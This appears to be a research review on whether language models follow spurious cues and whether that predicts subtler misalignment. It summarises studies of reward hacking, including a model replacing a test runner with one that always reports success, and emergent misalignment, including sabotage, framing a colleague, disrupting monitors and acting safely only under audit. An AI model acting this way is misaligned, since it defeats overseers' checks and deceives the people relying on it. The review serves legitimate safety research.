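Internal methods are most useful when nobody has thought of the cue or the available data contain no cases where the cue and the goal conflict. An input test could have exposed the aeroplane classifier's use of blue padding, but nobody thought to vary the padding until they noticed it in the grouped maps. When a model recognises a test without saying so, that is even harder to detect from outside, because a tester who adds or removes signs of testing sees only how the model's behaviour changes.

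Input tests can find cues that have no clear location or name inside the network. Adebayo and colleagues added blur to pictures and found which classifiers depended on it, although explanations of those classifiers did not show the dependence. Input tests also measure how much a cue changes a model's behaviour, something that finding an internal feature does not show.

Internal methods can also miss a cue that is absent from the inputs they examine. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and treated everyone else normally. None of the activation-based tools helped the auditor find this. Several examined activations from 50 generic prompts, which probably never triggered the behaviour. When the auditor had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then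 compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

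## Do more capable models follow cues less?

If cue-following disappeared as models improved, developers would need fewer tests and audits. Whether more capable models follow cues less depends on how they were improved. Developers can train a model on more text, give it more parameters, let it reason for longer before it answers, or put it through more reinforcement learning. New models often combine these changes, but experiments that separate them give different results.

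### More pretraining

*Pretraining* is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict words in ordinary text. Developers then *fine-tune* it on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned several models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, the test set that exposes reliance on word overlap. Guessing scores 50% on HANS:

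| Model | Pretraining text | Accuracy on MultiNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size | None | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT, base size | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT, large size | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, base size | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa, large size | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Both changes helped. At base size, ten times as much text added 11.6 points on HANS, while tripling BERT's parameters added 8.9.

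Tu and colleagues found that pretraining made models better at learning from the few training examples that contradict the word-overlap cue, but that the models still needed those examples. The researchers removed the non-entailment examples with the most word overlap. Once they had removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models did about as badly on HANS as models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did no harm. By the researchers' count, only 727 of the 393,000 training examples had complete word overlap and an answer other than entailment.

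The models also learned these exceptions late. Accuracy on ordinary questions levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when the ordinary score stops improving will therefore get a model that relies more on the cue.

Pretraining helped much less with a similar cue in a dataset of paired questions, where two questions with the same words usually had the same meaning. On pairs that broke this rule, BERT scored 40.6% without pretraining, and the best pretrained model scored 42.6%. The training data contained 247 such exceptions, but their sentences were long and complicated. Even after training directly on about 12,000 similar pairs, the models struggled to reach 90%, whereas they quickly reached 100% with the same number of HANS sentences. The number of conflict cases a model needs therefore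 depends on how hard the intended target is to learn.

### More parameters

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. They gave prizes to 11 of the 99 entries, but none met the criteria for the two higher prize levels. In several winning tasks, a familiar pattern conflicted with an instruction. In one, models had to complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". Small models guessed, while larger ones tended to choose "dog". In another, models were asked to write a version of "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" that ended in "heavy", and larger models were more likely to write "fonder" anyway.

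McKenzie and colleagues suggest that some of these tasks contain an easier *distractor task*, such as recalling what a beagle is. A small model can do neither task, so it scores about 50% on two-option questions. A medium-sized model can do only the distractor task, so its score falls below chance. A large enough model might do the real task, and its score would rise again.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, improved throughout on one and kept falling on four. Adding a single worked example to the prompt stopped the steady decline on those four. Even where performance recovered, the largest model often did no better than the smallest. GPT-4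 did very well on a logic task that most of the larger models had failed, but on the altered sayings it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

Later evidence also shows no simple relationship between model size and cue-following. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama models on instructions with misleading features in either 10% or 90% of the examples. With one method of preference training, the higher proportion reduced accuracy more in the 70-billion-parameter model (from 42.4% to 38.2%) than in the 3-billion-parameter model (from 37.4% to 35.8%), though the larger model was still more accurate. When the models instead learned by imitating answers, the largest of the three sizes was the least accurate at the 90% level. These differences are small and come from one task.

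*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. These problems make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. Some problems would show this pattern by chance, and the result does not establish that the larger models were following cues.

### Longer reasoning

A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer, which often helps. When Wei and colleagues added worked reasoning to the example in the prompt, PaLM improved on most of the contest's tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which more reasoning hurts performance. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the developers of open models. In one set of experiments, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In another,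 they did not specify an amount, but collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length.

The simplest task began with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", followed it with irrelevant statements about probability or irrelevant Python code, and ended by asking how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. When the researchers asked for more reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the probability statements and about 80% with the code. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly steady with the probability statements and improved with the code.

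DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five probability statements was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest, but asking it to reason for longer did not produce this drop. A model may write more when it is already failing to solve a problem, so experiments that vary how much reasoning is requested are better evidence of whether longer reasoning causes errors.

Another version mentioned the odds that two people in a room share a birthday and then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the Birthday Paradox and started to solve it. Adding irrelevant puzzles tended to make the models more accurate, especially o3, probably because the paradox became harder to recognise. This suggests that the familiar wording misled the models more than the puzzles did.

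The researchers also asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study correlated most strongly with grades, at 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, while Qwen3-32B improved and several other models showed no clear trend. Adding examples of 8 or 16 students with their actual grades to the prompt largely corrected the problem. Like conflict cases in training, these examples gave the models evidence about which features mattered.

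Longer reasoning hardly reduced performance on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks or on standard arithmetic tests. So the failures that appear in larger models differ from those that appear with longer reasoning. The models tested were current in mid-2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in a newer test, which added distracting material to 11 benchmarks. When this material resembled the question but did not help to answer it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 38%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter model by 81%. These averages are harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. The ordinary averages fell by 29% and 45%. Measured by the harmonic mean, the scores of Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters fell by 44% and 41%, so greater size helped only a little. With distractors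 present, accuracy also fell as reasoning grew longer.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes unnecessary reasoning that only wastes computation from unnecessary reasoning that makes the answer worse. It argues that making models more efficient does not by itself fix the errors.

### More reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make a model more resistant to distractors if the training includes them and the reward is correct. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way. With distractors that resembled the question, its average score rose from 24.6 to 31.5 when the reward depended on the final answer, and to 33.4 when they also rewarded the model for identifying useful information.

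The results differ when the reward itself favours the wrong behaviour. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on text versions of simple grid games. Each game has an *observed reward*, which the researchers used for training, and a *hidden reward*, which measures what the designers wanted. The prompts described the grid and the available moves but not the goal.

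In the game Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden square. Crossing it always lowers the hidden reward, but it lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it can also collect rewards by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Before training, the models did badly on both rewards in both games. These are the approximate results for the two larger models after training:

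| Model | Absent Supervisor, observed | Absent Supervisor, hidden | Boat Race, observed | Boat Race, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 25 | 10 | 22 | 0 |
| 14 billion | 40 | 25 | 22 | 0 |

The smaller models learned the same exploits. In Absent Supervisor, the figures for the 7-billion-parameter model cover only two of its three runs because the third made little progress. Çağatan and Zhao say the gap between the rewards narrowed at 14 billion parameters, but it is about 15 points at both sizes in these rounded figures. They stopped the 14-billion-parameter runs in these two games early to save money, so the final gap could have been different.

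The training method makes four attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that earn more than the others. If an agent would complete a lap in only 1 attempt in 1,000, about 99.6% of these groups contain no completed lap to reinforce. Çağatan and Zhao therefore blame a lack of exploration. They tried several remedies:

- giving credit for individual steps instead of whole attempts
- telling the model to explore and question the obvious move
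- showing it its last ten steps instead of two
- adding a bonus for randomness

None of these stopped the exploits. The prompt to explore only delayed them, and a larger bonus for randomness made the model's output incoherent.

However, better exploration might not have been enough. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more observed reward than the safe route, so an agent that found the safe route would still have a reason to abandon it. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that was not trained on the game, completed laps. Its hidden reward was 48, but its observed reward was 24, only slightly more than the 22 that the trained models earned by going back and forth. The trained models therefore had little observed reward to gain by switching to laps.

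Information from outside the reward helped. When the researchers told another large model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. They did not report whether the same instruction would prevent the exploit during reinforcement learning.

Scale did help with a different problem. In a game about crossing an island, the smaller models learned to head for the water, because drowning quickly lost them less reward than wandering. In one run, the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal instead, but this was not consistent across runs. The reward in this game was correct, so a more capable agent could get more of it by doing what the designers wanted.

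### Consistent errors or a hot mess?

A model that follows a cue should make the same error repeatedly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail in this consistent way, as if pursuing a wrong goal, or make different errors on each attempt. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

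Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. If a model gives the same wrong answer in eight of nine attempts and the right answer once, its error-incoherence is about 0.125, because most of its error is bias.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions and programming. Errors were less consistent on questions that led to longer reasoning, and also in longer answers to the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, but that trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the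 steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) object in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that error-incoherence can rise simply because a model has become more accurate. If a model is right in eight of nine attempts, its error-incoherence is 1, the maximum, because its typical answer is correct and all its error counts as variance.

The same problem affects averages over many questions. Suppose a weaker model is right 80% of the time on 50 questions and always gives the same wrong answer on another 50. Its error-incoherence is 10/60, or about 0.17. A stronger model is right 95% of the time on 90 questions and always gives the same wrong answer on the other 10. Its error-incoherence is 4.5/14.5, or about 0.31, even though it departs from its usual answer less than half as often as the weaker model does.

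Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data using four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of one benchmark, the largest model in each of three families was more consistent than the smallest by all four measures. These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues, because a larger model can vary less overall while a greater share of its remaining errors comes from variation.

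In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM questions the paper's conclusions about safety, arguing that even a consistent error is not evidence of a wrong goal if it is caused by a lack of ability. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that the link with longer reasoning may come from the questions, because a long argument can make more of the possible answers seem plausible. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes repeating the important information just before a model acts, to find out whether the model had lost track of it or had a more basic fault. The post predicts that losing track is the main cause but does not report a test.

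These experiments also provide little evidence about cues that training rewards. Hägele and colleagues believe the rewards in their tasks were close to what the designers intended. They warn that bias from a badly specified reward could come to dominate as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds.

### Which cues fade?

No experiment has tested one cue across all four kinds of improvement, so any general answer is partly an inference. As models improve, they are most likely to stop following crude cues that plenty of training data contradicts. A model with better pretraining needs fewer counterexamples to stop following a cue, and a larger model may be able to do a task that a smaller model replaces with an easier one.

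A model is more likely to keep following a cue if nothing in training contradicts it. Once Tu and colleagues had removed the training examples that contradicted the word-overlap cue, pretraining no longer protected models from relying on it. All three sizes of Tülu 3 also learned the same accidental habits. If the reward favours the cue, a more capable model may even be better at exploiting it. The model can then learn that the behaviour is unwanted only from another source, such as a corrected reward or a clear instruction.

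## Does visible cue-following predict subtler wrong goals?

People often cite crude examples of cue-following as a warning about capable models pursuing a goal that their developers did not intend and ordinary tests do not reveal. That warning can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The process that makes today's systems follow cues will also operate in stronger agents | Stronger and stronger agents trained where a cue accompanies the target, then tested on conflict cases |
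| Prediction | A model that follows crude cues more than other models do is also more likely to have subtler wrong goals | Scores for both in many models, compared at equal capability |
| Spread | Training a model to exploit one cue makes it misbehave more widely | Copies of one model, trained alike except for the exploitable cue, then tested on unrelated tasks |

Any of these claims can be true without the others. If every strong model sought its evaluators' approval instead of the truth, persistence would hold, but prediction would fail because the models wouldn't differ in this respect. If developers trained models to stop following crude cues but left the wider misbehaviour in place, spread could hold while prediction failed. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin shows how a wrong goal can arise, which is relevant to persistence, but it can't show whether crude and subtle failures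 tend to occur together.

### When approval marks the truth

Suppose developers want a model to answer questions truthfully, so they reward the answers that an evaluator judges to be correct. The goal is truthfulness and the cue is the evaluator's approval. The two never conflict as long as the evaluator is always right.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) analysed this case mathematically. *Eliciting latent knowledge* means training a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. They define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable, so an honest system can still be mistaken.

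One of their examples is a model that judges whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and every label is right. Later the model meets code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Suppose there are 1,000 programs in training and 100 subtly faulty ones afterwards, and the model is able to spot every fault:

| | Model that reports the truth | Model that predicts the engineer's verdict |
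|---|---|---|
| Training: answers the engineer approves | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Later: answers the engineer would approve | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Later: correct answers | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The argument for the general result has four steps:

1. In every training situation, the evaluator's best guess is the truth.
2. The behaviour that earns the most reward is therefore the same for a model that aims at the truth and a model that aims at approval.
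3. A training procedure that has no preference among models with the best possible training behaviour may produce either one.
4. If the evaluator would be wrong in at least one situation outside training, the two models give different answers there.

Even with perfect labels, no procedure of this kind is certain to produce an honest model, because the training data don't determine which rule the model learns. A network can learn position instead of shape for the same reason.

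Flawed labels can make matters worse by penalizing truthful answers. If the engineer always misses one kind of fault, and 30 of the 1,000 training programs have it, the truthful model earns 970 approvals and the other model still earns 1,000. Friedl and colleagues proved that when an evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn, any model that earns the most reward in all conditions must simulate the evaluator. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, since a model can't predict them.

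The result about perfect labels depends heavily on the third step. Real training procedures have inductive biases, so the theorem doesn't establish which rule a real model would learn. Predicting the engineer's verdict might be the more complicated rule, because it requires a model of the engineer as well as of the code. But a language model already learned to predict what people write in pretraining, so human verdicts may be easy for it to predict.

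Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question is about the value of one of them. Their result about patterned mistakes requires that the model's answers affect nothing except its reward, which is a poor description of an assistant whose answers change what its user does next. The impossibility result covers only training that depends on behaviour. It does not cover feedback based on a model's internal activity, which the researchers suggest studying.

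Greater capability does not make the two goals distinguishable in training, which is a reason to take seriously the possibility that a wrong goal persists in more capable models. But this argument applies just as well to a model that has never followed a crude cue, so it is not evidence that visible cue-following predicts subtler wrong goals.

### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

The best-known evidence for spread is *emergent misalignment*, broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. Such models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

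How often this happens depends on the questions and the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the original study's headline rate of 20% came from eight questions its researchers had picked because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 prompts and compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of 12 open models, only two became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one.

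Both of the consistently affected models had over 200 billion parameters, and the effect grew with size across all the models (a correlation of 0.67). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relationship with size among eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. The two results are compatible, since the largest of these eight had 70 billion parameters and the correlation in the first study came mostly from much larger models.

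Domingues and colleagues provide the better evidence that bad training answers caused the change. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers. They measured misbehaviour on a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible rate. The models trained on bad answers averaged 0.233, and those trained on good answers averaged −0.023.

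The misbehaviour often appears late in training. In one run, Schreiber and Goldstein found that DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding skill after 8 of 40 steps and showed no measurable misalignment. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. Stopping early did not work for models trained on reckless medical advice, which became misaligned much earlier. However, their training resembles the test questions about harm, so some of their measured misalignment is behaviour they were directly trained to produce.

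A popular explanation is that a model already contains a representation of a malicious character from pretraining, and that narrow training strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a direct test in which researchers identified directions in a model's activations that corresponded to this character and removed them throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. If the explanation is right, how far misalignment spreads depends on what a model associates with the behaviour it learns, and a behaviour without sinister associations may not spread at all.

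The fine-tuned models imitated plainly harmful answers, but following a cue is usually not malicious. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models, for example, was mostly harmless. A closer test of whether a learned behavior spreads is to let a model find an exploit for itself and see what else changes.

### When models learn to hack their rewards

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in 2025, using coding tasks from the company's production training. They taught the model some ways to cheat, either by describing them in the prompt or by first training it on invented documents about them. The model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved in tests unrelated to the coding tasks, for instance by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users.

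Outsiders could not check whether this depended on Claude or on Anthropic's private training methods, so researchers at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open models (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). They used programming-contest problems and three cheats, including ending the program early with a signal that means success. When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four models still learned to cheat. When the researchers used documents instead of prompt descriptions, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

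The wider misbehaviour was patchy. These are the rates for the Olmo models that learned about the cheats from documents:

| Model and run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Betley and colleagues' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% | 2.1% |
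| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% | 2.7% |

In the first row, one test contributes 10.8 of the 12.8 points, so the average is weak evidence of a generally malicious model. The researchers also trained copies on the same problems with the cheats disabled. The larger Olmo model was clearly more misaligned than its copy, but the difference was less certain for the smaller one, because its copy had also become more prone to misbehave.

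Another pair of researchers got a more sharply negative result in 2026 with two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b. They trained the models with reinforcement learning on a wide range of coding tasks, without telling them about any cheats. Both models learned to cheat often. GPT-OSS frequently wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and once passed a set of tests by replacing the program that ran them with one that always reported success.

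The cheating carried over unevenly to coding tasks the models had not trained on. In unfamiliar settings, they tended to try the first exploit they thought of and then give up. On the six kinds of test that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, misbehaviour stayed close to zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed even before training. The pair concluded that the models had learned a collection of tricks and a mild tendency to use them.

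A study by IBM and the University of Notre Dame, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, also found that exploits carry over. In IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, the company describes four training games with built-in loopholes:

- harmful and harmless prompts came in different writing styles
- the model reported whether its own answers were correct, with only occasional audits
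- the reward for a summary depended on how many words it shared with a reference text
- the model could edit the field that held its score

In the writing-style game, models learned to respond safely to one style and unsafely to another. This cue-following is dangerous because a safety auditor may write more formally than an ordinary user, so a model could behave safely in the audit and unsafely with users. Learning one exploit also helped models carry out or discover others, and a model trained on a cheating model's answers cheated more.

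IBM Research presents this as a sign that misalignment could build up over generations of models. But the transfer it describes is from one exploit to another, as in the Kimi and GPT-OSS experiment. A model can get better at exploiting scoring systems without becoming willing to frame a colleague. The article also gives no rates, so it doesn't show how strong the transfer was.

### Why the experiments disagree

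| | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Golechha and colleagues | Kimi and GPT-OSS experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Anthropic's production coding tasks | Programming-contest problems | Varied coding tasks, some written for the experiment |
| Cheats available | A few that work on any problem | The same few | Many, often specific to the problem |
| How models learned of the cheats | Documents or prompts | Documents or prompts | By trial and error |
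| Cheating | Consistent | Consistent, except GPT-OSS with documents alone | Consistent, but weaker in Kimi |
| Wider misbehaviour | Consistent across tests | Inconsistent | Almost none |

Immunity in some models is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both Kimi and GPT-OSS became broadly misaligned when the same researchers trained them to imitate insecure code. But model families do differ in how far cheating itself spreads. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that GPT-OSS models carried a tendency to cheat from one coding problem to another much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

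The documents are a more promising explanation. They present cheating as a named topic, and may teach a model to associate it with bad AI systems before the model ever cheats. Golechha and colleagues found that training on the documents alone raised misbehaviour in two of their four models, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues did not see this in their models. But both teams found some wider misbehaviour in models that had learned about the cheats only from prompts, so the documents can't be necessary for it.

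Those prompts told the models not to cheat, so reinforcement learning rewarded disobedience as well as cheating. Perhaps the disobedience leads to misbehaviour elsewhere. The researchers who trained Kimi and GPT-OSS tried something similar, adding a strongly worded ban partway through training. Cheating dipped and then recovered, and the models' reasoning never mentioned the ban. Misbehaviour elsewhere still didn't rise. This suggests that disobedience alone isn't enough to cause it, although a model that has already learned to cheat may react differently to a ban than one trained with it from the start.

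The variety of cheats could matter too. A model that repeats three cheats thousands of times might come to represent itself as a cheat, while one that needs a new trick for each problem might only learn the tricks. But the researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and the opposite prediction had seemed at least as natural beforehand.

Some of the gap may come from measurement. Golechha and colleagues found that the original grading method counted confused or garbled answers from small models as misaligned, and replaced it with a stricter one. Weaker training may also explain some of the gap, particularly for Kimi. Researchers may also not have published failed attempts to produce the effect, which would make spread look more common than it is.

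No two of these experiments differ in only one respect, so comparing them can't show which difference explains their results. A better design would use one model and one training method, and independently vary whether the model first reads documents about cheating and whether it needs few cheats or many. There is good evidence that learning one exploit encourages similar exploits. Whether it also produces unrelated malice seems to depend on conditions that nobody has isolated.

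### Misbehaviour that depends on a cue

A model can pass standard tests and still be broadly misaligned when something in the prompt resembles its bad training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when the researchers changed the road trip in "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

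They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions:

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, standard questions | GPT-4o, asked to answer as a Python string |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% misaligned |
| 90% | Under 0.4% misaligned | 25.0% misaligned |

Training on harmless conversations afterwards did not reliably fix this. Models could still misbehave in response to code-like prompts after 10,000 such examples.

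In these models, misbehaviour had spread to content well beyond the training task but stayed tied to the task's setting. The harmless examples had taught the models to treat the absence of fish or code as the cue to behave well. This makes the negative results on reward hacking harder to interpret, because a low score on general questions is weaker evidence that misbehaviour stayed within the training task than a low score on the same questions framed as coding tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that further safety training could leave a model misaligned only in some contexts.

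### Does training on good behaviour carry over?

If bad behaviour can spread from narrow training, good behaviour might too. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that language models trained on stories about well-behaved AI systems chose good actions about 75% of the time, compared with about 60% for models trained on stories about badly behaved ones. However, the test questions were similar to the stories.

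OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a larger test of the same documents. The company made three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, it trained one version on 230,000 documents about AI systems that acted well and another on the same number about AI systems that acted badly. The third version skipped this stage. OpenAI then trained all three on reasoning, mathematics and coding, but gave them no safety training.

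On questions like those in the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In conversation tests further from the documents, the versions trained on good and bad examples mostly did equally well, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On one test of concern for people's long-term welfare, the version trained on bad examples did best. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as impossible coding problems, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

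The documents may have made the topic of AI safety more prominent without teaching the model which side to take. OpenAI says they may also have made the model better at recognising a test. The experiment used one set of documents at one point in training, so other methods may carry over better. Still, the result resembles the negative results on reward hacking, in that the training changed behaviour in situations like those it covered and had less effect as situations became less similar.

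### What existing results imply about prediction

Studies of spread change a model and observe the effects. Researchers have produced much less evidence on whether visible cue-following predicts subtler wrong goals, which is a question about differences between models.

The most relevant result comes from Domingues and colleagues, who measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in 104 fine-tuned models. After they removed average differences between datasets, one factor accounted for 77.5% of the variation. A model that became more toxic than others trained on the same data also tended to become more deceptive and discriminatory, as one would expect if a general disposition lay behind many specific failures.

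But the factor misses important differences between models. Among pairs of models with identical scores on the original eight questions, the typical pair differed by 0.28 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, four times what chance in the choice of test items would produce. Most of the largest gaps were in deception. Schreiber and Goldstein similarly found that only 5 of 15 affected cases showed both broad misalignment and untruthfulness, so a developer who tested for one could miss the other.

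These studies also compared models that researchers had deliberately trained on bad answers. The shared factor may mainly reflect how strongly fine-tuning of any kind affects each model. It might not exist among ordinary models that differ in how much they rely on word overlap or flattery.

Visible cheating may predict a subtler habit of seeking apparent success and still be a poor predictor of hostility. Kimi and GPT-OSS cheated openly and often but scored near zero on tests of wider misbehaviour, which measured sabotage and malice. After training, both did worse on tests of whether a model pursues a visible score instead of the task.

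### A direct test of prediction

Researchers could test the claim by scoring many models on crude cues and then checking how well those scores predict behaviour on subtle ones that they have kept aside. The study might run as follows:

1. Collect at least 100 models from different developers, including several trained from the same starting point with different data or random seeds.
2. Measure each model's response to crude cues using counterfactual edits. For example, add an alarming word to a harmless request, or add jargon to the worse of two answers that the model must judge. Use only items that the model handles correctly without the cue, so that lack of ability doesn't count as cue-following.
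3. Publish the scores and the predictions based on them.
4. Have a second team, which has not seen the scores, test the models on conflicts between approval and truth.

The fourth step must distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of knowledge. Testers could give a model a program with a hidden fault and ask whether the program works, with no reviewer in the scenario. If the model finds the fault, they would present the same program again, but say that a reviewer has already praised it and will grade the model's answer. The subtle score would be the share of previously found faults that the model now fails to report. Testers should repeat this with and without signs that the model is being tested, and with prompts that resemble its training tasks, since either can change the result.

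Capability could produce a misleading correlation. Suppose crude and subtle scores correlate at 0.5 across models, but more capable models do better on both, with a correlation of −0.7 between capability and each score. The correlation that remains at equal capability is:

(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7²) = 0.01 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.02

The crude score would then add almost nothing to what a developer could predict from an ordinary ability test. Developers should also compare it with predictions based on the model's activations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on test prompts, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answers to those prompts would be afterwards.

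The number of models matters as much as the quality of the tests. With 30 models, a measured correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.07 to 0.60. With 100 models, the range narrows to 0.11 to 0.47. Both ranges assume the models are independent, but models from one developer often share training data.

A correlation would not show whether following crude cues causes subtler wrong goals or is only a symptom of something else, such as careless training data. To find out, the researchers could take some models that follow crude cues, retrain them on conflict cases until they stop, and repeat the subtle tests. If the subtle scores also improved, fixing visible failures would be a useful safety measure. If those scores stayed the same, retraining would have removed a warning sign without fixing the subtler problem.
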